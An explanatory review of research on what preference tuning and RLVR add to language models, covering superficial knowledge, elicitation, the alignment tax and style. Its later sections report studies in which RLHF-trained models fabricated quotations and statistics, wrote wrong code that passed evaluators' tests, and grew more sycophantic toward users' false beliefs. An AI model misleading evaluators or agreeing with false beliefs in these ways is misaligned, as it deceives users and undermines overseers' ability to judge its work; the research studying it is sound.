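Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a finished assistant's improvement is superficial. Their method relies on how a language model is built. A stack of layers first converts the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token:

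scores = W × f(text)

The researchers kept the base model's earlier layers fixed and trained only an adjustment to the weights of its final layer, so that its next-token probabilities came as close as possible to those of the finished assistant. They call whatever this adjustment can learn "superficial knowledge", because the adjustment changes which tokens the model chooses but not how it combines information from the text.

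They applied the method to Llama-2 and its chat version, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Besides the GSM mathematics problems, they used Toxigen to test for toxic replies, AdvBench to test replies to harmful questions, and TruthfulQA to test whether answers are factual. Lower scores are better on Toxigen and AdvBench.

| | Base model | Base model with adjusted final layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
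| GSM, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxigen, 7B | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxigen, 13B | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvBench, 7B | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvBench, 13B | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The model with the adjusted final layer did as well as the chat model on both safety tests. A refusal depends heavily on its opening words, and the adjusted model matched the chat model almost perfectly over about the first ten tokens of an answer. But the 7B model fine-tuned on LIMA's thousand examples scored 0.84 on AdvBench, worse than the base model.

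On mathematics, the adjusted layer recovered 53% of the chat model's improvement at the smaller size and 62% at the larger. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 94% and 67%. One published example suggests what was missing. The problem asks for the total cost of three orders of pastries, priced by the dozen. The base model ignored the quantities and added the three prices. With the adjusted layer, it calculated each order's cost correctly, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

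The gap on mathematics is good evidence that tuning changed more than the choice of words. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because changes to the earlier layers may also help a model use skills it already has. More than half of the improvement was available from the base model's own internal processing, even though that model solved fewer than 7% of the problems unaided. This comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, and neither can the token-by-token comparison of Llama-2 with its chat version.

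### What RLHF adds to imitation

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did separate the two stages by comparing SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on two tasks. For the first, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For the second, they tested existing instruction-following models on increasingly unfamiliar requests, the hardest of which contained several steps that often built on one another. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer.

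RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. The evidence is more mixed on whether RLHF also generalises better, meaning that it loses less quality on unfamiliar inputs. The two versions lost similar amounts on news articles and on the moderately unfamiliar instructions, but the RLHF version lost much less on the multi-step instructions.

A change in style alone can't easily explain that last result, because an answer that leaves out a step fails at the task however well it reads. But GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall and did not check each step, so a preference for longer or more polished answers could explain some of the difference.

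The researchers also found that RLHF made the summaries less varied. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, and the RLHF model's outputs were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They found no real difference on a third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another. They also found no meaningful difference on the instruction-following task, where the answers were longer and the measures may work less well.

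A loss of variety is visible only when several answers are compared. It may not matter to a person who wants one summary, but someone who asks for sixteen gets fewer distinct options. Less variety can also reduce what a model can do in practice, because trying again helps only if the next attempt is different.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use human preferences, so gains from it are not evidence of what preference tuning achieves. Researchers also disagree about whether the gains are new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of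 attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RLVR version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that current RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

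Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, it became able to solve some problems that its base version had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost a larger number that it could previously solve. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with a one-in-eight chance of success is almost certain to yield a correct answer in 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't extend the range of solvable problems and only narrows the variety of solutions. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in eight attempts out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with a refined version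 of this method solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with the base model's 16, but scored within 0.2 points of the base model on two other difficult tests. These results come from one training set and models of about the same size.

### How a large gain can still be elicitation

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all these improvements and call them *elicitation*, meaning that training brings out an ability the model already had. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to 90 times in 100 has become far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. This reply also applies to the mathematics results of Raghavendra and colleagues, who tested the base model without worked examples in the prompt and did not report how many problems it could solve in hundreds of attempts.

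To distinguish new ability from elicitation, researchers could collect problems that the base model fails in every one of a large number of attempts, even with a good prompt. They could then train the model without showing it the solutions and give it the same number of attempts again. If it now solves a substantial share of the problems, that is evidence of new ability. If training only raises the success rate on problems the base model sometimes solved, elicitation is enough to explain the gain. The untrained model also needs a second round of attempts, because it might solve some of the failed problems by chance. For example, a problem it solves on average once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256.

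The best evidence for new ability on this kind of comparison comes from SFT. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both had. The earlier models that imitated ChatGPT's conversations showed no such gain. Imitation can apparently extend a model's abilities when the examples contain the reasoning needed for the task, though this evidence comes from comparing one model with its base.

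Even a clear success on this test would leave some room for disagreement about whether the model had gained a new skill or improved the ones it had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) observes that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length, so improving existing skills can let a model reach solutions it previously could not. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts and would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed about one time in eight, even though it could already perform every step before the improvement.

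Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but researchers could find out which kind of change occurred by giving the base model the correct work up to each step and asking for the next step. If it can usually continue, training made its existing skills more reliable. If it fails at a particular step no matter how many times it tries, but the trained model succeeds, training has added something. Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of errors in arithmetic reasoning. These findings could both be right,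 since the two papers measured different things.

Kirk and colleagues provide a limited version of the repeated-attempts test for preference tuning. They sampled 16 answers from the SFT model and had the reward model pick the best. On summarisation, GPT-4 rated these picks above the RLHF model's output, so the SFT model could already write summaries at least as good and only lacked a way to choose among them. On instruction following, the RLHF model beat the best of 16. That could mean it had gained an ability the SFT model lacked, but a larger sample might have closed the gap.

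## The view that a pleasanter, easier assistant is a more helpful one

Someone who asks a question once and reads one answer has little reason to care whether training added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. Ouyang and colleagues showed the largest GPT-3 a short function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what a list named C in the code was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none of them. It does answer the question in about half of its attempts, so it had some of the relevant knowledge. InstructGPT answered that the list stores the coefficients while the function runs, which the researchers considered not quite correct.

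On this view, training that makes an assistant pleasanter and easier to use makes it more helpful, even if the model learned nothing from the training. People can't use knowledge that they can't get at, read or act on, so an assistant that is easier to deal with helps them more. Enjoyment is also worth something in itself, as it is in a well-written book.

People may enjoy an answer because it is easy to use, meaning that it follows the request and is clear and complete. They may also enjoy it because it fits them, for instance by explaining something at their level, or because it is pleasant to read. Ease of use and pleasure can occur separately, as in dry instructions that work or a witty reply to the wrong question. Most of the evidence that a pleasanter, easier assistant is more helpful concerns ease of use.

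### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

The best-known evidence is the 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT. It compared a base model with its tuned versions, all long obsolete, on requests from real customers, mostly for writing and brainstorming.

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their raters through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a screening test that measured how well they recognised sensitive content, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings and how carefully they answered delicate prompts. The test did not cover subject expertise, and the researchers generally told raters to skip items that required knowledge they lacked. Of the nineteen raters who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

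Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of following instructions lowered the figure to 71%. Supervised fine-tuning did better than prompting, and reinforcement learning from human feedback did better still. A separate group of raters, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

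Raters even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model probably didn't win on knowledge or general ability, since it scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, compared with GPT-3's 79%. The preference figures are consistent with two explanations. A defender of this view would say that people get more out of a less capable model if it is easier to use, while a sceptic would say that the raters didn't notice what the small model got wrong.

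The raters' answers to more specific questions are more informative about the outputs themselves than an overall preference is, because a rater can count paragraphs or compare a summary with its source. The raters found that InstructGPT more often obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and less often missed the task altogether. On closed tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should use only the input, they found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT was easier to use and, on closed tasks, more accurate, but it still had trouble with requests that combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

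Ouyang and colleagues also tested truthfulness without supplying a source, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. When the prompt included six example questions and answers, automatic graders judged 25% of the large GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. This suggests that most of the gain came from preference tuning, although InstructGPT started from a slightly different SFT model from the one tested.

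The improvement depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, GPT-3 scored 24% and InstructGPT 32%. InstructGPT's answers were true 61% of the time, but nearly half of those true answers were uninformative. The researchers called the overall improvement in human evaluations small but significant. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which raters had preferred to a much larger model but which did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of its own size.

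### The alignment tax

RLHF also made the model worse on some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
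| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy in the last column was to keep training the model on ordinary text during RLHF. The researchers added a term to the training objective:

expected reward − KL penalty + γ × E[log π(x)]

Here x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, π(x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to it, and E is the average over such passages. The added term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets the term's weight. The researchers used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining passages for every answer the reward model scored. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models they trained this way.

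Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to raters' preferences. A stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model worked less well. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty to 100 times its usual strength didn't fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it significantly reduced the reward.

The remedy was also incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, the large GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. SFT alone had lowered the score to 15.8, so preference tuning was not the main cause. As with Natural Questions, the scoring may exaggerate the loss, because DROP, like SQuADv2, is scored by comparing an answer's words with a short expected answer.

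Ouyang and colleagues also questioned how much such tests matter to users. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up only about 18%. A lower score on a reading test may therefore matter little to most customers, though it would matter to one who needs facts extracted from documents.

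Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on a model's other abilities depended on the model's size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with RLHF and tested them on general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. The small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. The training seems to have given the large models a better idea of how to answer, much as worked examples would have. TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts, was the only test on which the large models did not improve.

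The results for programming were similar. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, with almost no code in the feedback data. RLHF made the small models worse at writing functions and the large ones better. The largest also beat its starting model when both had 100 attempts at each problem, unlike the RLVR models that Yue and colleagues tested. But the improvement was modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the prompt improved the starting model slightly more than RLHF did.

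The experiment may have favoured the large models, because the researchers collected most of their feedback on answers from models with 52 billion parameters and used a format for multiple-choice questions that tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Even so, the results show that preference tuning need not make a large model worse at standard tests.

### Lambert's defence of style

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer". He says that people who use the phrase treat style as superficial, although readers constantly get value from it. His example is *Sapiens*, a bestseller that retells existing material. He also argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys. His two answers about RLHF illustrate this in a small way, since the more structured one also explained more.

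The comparison with books supports part of the argument. Millions of people who would never open the research behind a popular history read the book and learn from it, although its facts aren't new. But readers of *Sapiens* can consult reviews by historians, whereas usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer and nobody reviews it.

Lambert's main example from AI is Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Its chat versions scored very highly on Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Lambert says people generally accept that they scored well because they had a more fun personality and were more succinct and clever than other models of the time. He writes that if RLHF only makes models more fun, "that is delivered value".

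Lambert cites no experiment that isolates the effect of personality, and the votes could have had another cause. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, an earlier version of his argument from 2024, quotes Meta as saying that preference training also greatly improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding. According to Meta, the model sometimes produced correct reasoning on a hard question but could not select it, and preference training taught it to do so. Some visitors may have voted for Llama 3 because its answers were more often right, which would be a benefit of preference tuning but not evidence about personality.

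Lambert concedes that developers can take this kind of training too far. He calls long answers with heavy formatting, lists and emojis "chattiness", and says too much preference tuning for chat can severely harm a model's mathematics and coding. He quotes the developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models, who reported that DPO improved people's ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The penalty on drift doesn't reliably prevent this because, as Interconnects explains, a model has enough parameters to change substantially while staying close to its starting point on the data where developers measure the drift. According to *Lecture 9*, from Lambert's course on RLHF, models usually improve early in training and then get worse.

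Much of this chattiness also came from training on the preferences of models rather than people. Interconnects notes that in 2024 most popular preference datasets for open models used another model, such as GPT-4, to pick the better answer. GPT-4 favoured long answers in a style like its own. A model trained on its choices learned to write the answers GPT-4 would pick, which is weaker evidence that people would enjoy them.

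Some developers handled the trade-off better. Starling Beta, a 2024 model, became wordier after preference tuning and rose ten places on Arena, and Lambert judges that the extra length helped its readers. The developers of Olmo 3, released in 2025, also did a lot of chat training, but they chose a final version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning over candidates that scored higher on chat tests graded by a model, evidently because they thought it was more useful than the more pleasing candidates.

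### Ease, fit and pleasure

The InstructGPT evaluation is good evidence that training on human preferences makes a model easier to use. Raters recorded whether each answer attempted the right task, obeyed its constraints and stayed within the source text, and InstructGPT did better on all three. Bai and colleagues' results also support this, since a model that performs well without worked examples is easier to use than one that needs them.

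There is much less evidence that the answers suited the people who asked for them. Ouyang and colleagues' raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and could not see where the answers would appear. Most comparisons had only one rater, and the reward model learned a single standard from people who often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that no one model can satisfy everybody's preferences at once, and suggest building models that particular groups could adapt to their own preferences.

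Enjoyment is even harder to separate out. The InstructGPT raters gave each answer an overall score and answered specific questions about its content, but they were not asked whether they had enjoyed it. Arena votes presumably reflect some enjoyment, along with everything else that makes one answer better than another. The claim that enjoyment has value of its own doesn't really need an experiment, because people are entitled to like what they like. But an experiment would be needed to show how much of a model's popularity comes from enjoyment and how much from better answers.

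None of these studies measured benefit. Bai and colleagues came closest to discussing it. They hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' replies with those of their model trained to be helpful and harmless. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies 56% of the time. The researchers warned against reading much into this, because many of the writers' prompts were easy and often asked for help that they would not expect to have much practical value coming from an AI. They thought their models still fell well short of a skilled human assistant working over chat.

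### When the reader can't tell

The strongest objection to this view is that the person enjoying an answer may be unable to tell whether it is right. Bai and colleagues discuss a model's reply to a human writer's prompt asking for the origin of the word "gaol". The reply, which was fluent and confident, traced the word through Old French "gaolie" to Medieval Latin "gaolium", where the writer gave "gabiola", and added that people still use it for low-security prisons. Bai and colleagues say the reply contains subtle mistakes that most readers would struggle to detect without a reference book. They conclude that human feedback no longer properly penalises errors once they become this subtle.

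Being easy to read can make a false answer harder to spot. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a rambling answer about the flavour of the awakened mind. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, listed other theories, and noted the lack of hard evidence for any of them. Neither answer would fool anyone, because everybody knows that socks aren't food. If the question had been about an unfamiliar herbal supplement, GPT-3's answer would still have been obvious nonsense, but InstructGPT's measured tone would have made an invention sound like a summary of research.

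Defenders can reply that people use the answers they get and stop using tools that fail. Lambert describes something like this in the open models of late 2023 and early 2024. Many papers reported remarkable scores on chat tests, and one claimed that a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4. Lambert says few people adopted these models because they weren't robust in general use. OpenAI similarly assumed that people are less likely to adopt a model if tuning makes it worse at tasks they care about, a loss called the alignment tax.

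This reply works best where mistakes show up quickly. A programmer finds out when the code doesn't run, and a tenant who follows clear instructions for the wrong repair finds out when the radiator stays cold. Someone who believes a false etymology may never find out, and someone who takes bad pension advice may find out decades later. People also judge a tool by its whole record, so one that is right nine times out of ten is likely to keep its users, even those who believed the wrong answer.

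Continued use doesn't prove that a model gives good answers either. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the customer choosing a model may be a business that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want. Users may also stay with a model because they are fond of it, as some were of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether or not it gives them what they need.

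## The view that training on approval makes models look right without being right

Critics of training on human approval argue that it leads people to accept wrong answers more often. If a convincing mistake earns as much reward as a correct answer and is easier to produce, training will favour the mistake. This can happen even if the developer wants correct answers and the raters do their best.

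### Three ways of scoring an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put the argument in terms of three rewards:

- The *true reward* measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of one person with limited time, who may miss subtle errors or give too much credit to a long or assertive answer.
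- The *training reward* is a cheap automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model. RLHF raises only this one directly.

Some flaws in a training reward are easy to spot by reading the model's output. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that scored highly on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. A flaw that the reward model shares with people, such as giving too much credit to confident rhetoric, is more dangerous, because the human reward then rises with the training reward while the true reward stays the same. Developers can make the same mistake, so they may read a few of the answers and conclude that the model has improved.

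### An experiment with questions and programs

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on two tasks with known solutions. The first used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. They kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

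They started with supervised fine-tuning, using Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, then applied reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on about 8,500 human judgments of arguments of this kind and the other on about 39,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site.

The researchers had no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in APPS and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than they correlated with whether the program was correct (0.49).

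Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, made the final judgements on the answers to questions. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had already turned away applicants who tended to agree with whatever the model argued.

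The table shows what changed after RLHF. Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators considered correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, Arena reward model | Programs, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
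| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's output barely changed in any of the three settings, but evaluators made more errors in judging it. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

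The question task was very hard for the evaluators even before RLHF. Their error rate was above 40%, when random guessing would give about 50%. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the evaluators had three, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, their error rate was higher than random guessing would give.

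### What the persuasive wrong answers did

Both versions of the question model invented evidence, but the later version did it more convincingly. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The earlier version defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers saving money. The later version defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named economists and gains of billions of dollars a year, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics.

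The later model was also better at quoting real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking a quotation against the source didn't always help. It kept to the answer it chose, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. The later model's errors in reasoning about cause and effect were also harder to see.

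The programs misled people in a different way. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the later model's could pass all three to five, although the model had never seen them. In one example, the later model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

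The later model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. They were less likely to contain the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests instead, and the programs often passed simple tests.

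Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier version of their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the method did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### Was the training reward to blame?

As a control, the researchers trained both models on the true reward, which a model earned only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This indicates that most of the problem came from the training reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

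In the control, approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the training had rewarded right answers without improving the explanations, which evaluators often found unconvincing, and they often said they were unsure. Human approval can therefore fail to rise when a model has really improved, as well as rise when it hasn't.

The main result may not generalise far. Both models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old. The evaluators had a few minutes each, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors, although Wen and colleagues note that visitors to sites like Arena may spend only about a minute on a comparison. The programming reward came from incomplete automatic tests, not human judgements, so the result for programs is equally evidence of the risk of training on such tests.

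Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection, about the questions, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the experiment with the Arena reward model, using the original code, and reproduced the main pattern: reward rose during training and accuracy did not. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

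They traced this to the input. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified more than 86% as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage. Since the assistant usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the reward depended mainly on how persuasive the argument was.

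Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passage to both, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that accepts longer inputs. They also revised the reward model's instructions and had the assistant reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but restored the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement.

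Wen and colleagues defend both choices in a reply published with the forum version of the critique. They say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a rater who has no time to check a long document. They also say they built flawed rewards on purpose but never rewarded models for deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither the shortening nor the missing passage and described its methods as standard.

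The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since many raters do judge claims they can't check. It is weaker for the assistant, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold the text those answers depend on. The control run somewhat supports Wen and colleagues. It improved correctness, presumably with the same shortened passages, so the assistant could learn something about the right answers when the reward depended on correctness.

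The rerun doesn't settle whether RLHF made wrong answers more persuasive to people. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be unusually convincing when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues also think the programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

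The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to catch. The question result mostly shows what happens when neither the model nor its judge has access to the truth. Raters can be in a similar position when they assess work beyond their expertise, but this is a special case rather than the normal result of RLHF.

### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

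Wen and colleagues' experiment shows a gap between approval and correctness without giving a general rule for when one will appear. Shapira and colleagues derive such a rule for sycophancy. Their rule uses e^(β × reward), the factor by which ideal RLHF multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling. Call this factor the answer's weight. For any measurable trait g, such as agreeing with the user, the change caused by tuning is:

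E_tuned[g] − E_start[g] = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z

E_start and E_tuned are averages over the starting and tuned models' answers to the same prompt, r is the reward, and Z is the average weight under the starting model. A trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance, Cov, is positive, meaning that among the starting model's answers, those with the trait tend to have above-average weights. This is true regardless of why the reward model scores those answers highly.

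For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula simplifies to:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the answers that correct the user.

Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. For simplicity, all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. If 62% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, the Bradley-Terry model scores agreement higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 points. The first row of the table shows how often the ideal tuned model would agree, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

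| Starting model agrees | Raters who prefer agreement | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 41% | 75% |
| 1% | 62% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 38% | 21% | 6% |

With β = 4, optimisation amplifies the raters' modest preference for agreement, so the model agrees with the false belief more often than the raters prefer agreement. If raters prefer corrections, as in the last row, the same process makes the model less sycophantic.

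In the second row, the starting model almost always corrects the user. The factor p × (1 − p) is then close to zero, so optimisation has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect essentially disappears when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. The effect is greatest when the starting model is about as likely to agree with the user as to correct them. But if the starting model agrees even occasionally, strong enough optimisation can still make it agree often. In the second row, raising β to 10 would bring agreement to 57%.

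These figures describe an optimum that real training only approximates. At InstructGPT's setting of β = 50, the first row would reach almost 100%. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

The strength of optimisation can even affect whether agreement rises or falls, because quality varies among agreeing answers and among corrections. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other scores 5. At an optimisation strength of β = 1, agreement increases slightly. At β = 2, the high-scoring correction gets so much weight that agreement falls sharply. Similarly, raters may prefer agreement in most comparisons but strongly dislike a few agreeing answers, and the average reward can then favour correction.

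Other studies have observed that raters prefer agreement, and Shapira and colleagues also suggest why. An agreeing answer may seem more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If raters share the mistake, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

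### Testing the prediction

The researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and hinted at an answer. For example, one prompt asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

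Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so making the model larger didn't reduce it within this range of sizes. On the other 60% to 70%, correcting answers scored higher, so optimisation should make an assistant more accurate on those prompts. This result is less gloomy than the worked example, in which most raters preferred agreement.

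The measurement has some weaknesses. An answer written to support the user may be more encouraging or less hedged, and the reward models may have been responding to that tone. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also involve no real misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. They took several answers from a model that had gone through SFT and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is good support for the predicted direction, because the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different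 model.

The SFT model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it, across the prompts as a whole. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single pair of models.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward during training:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is:

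λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

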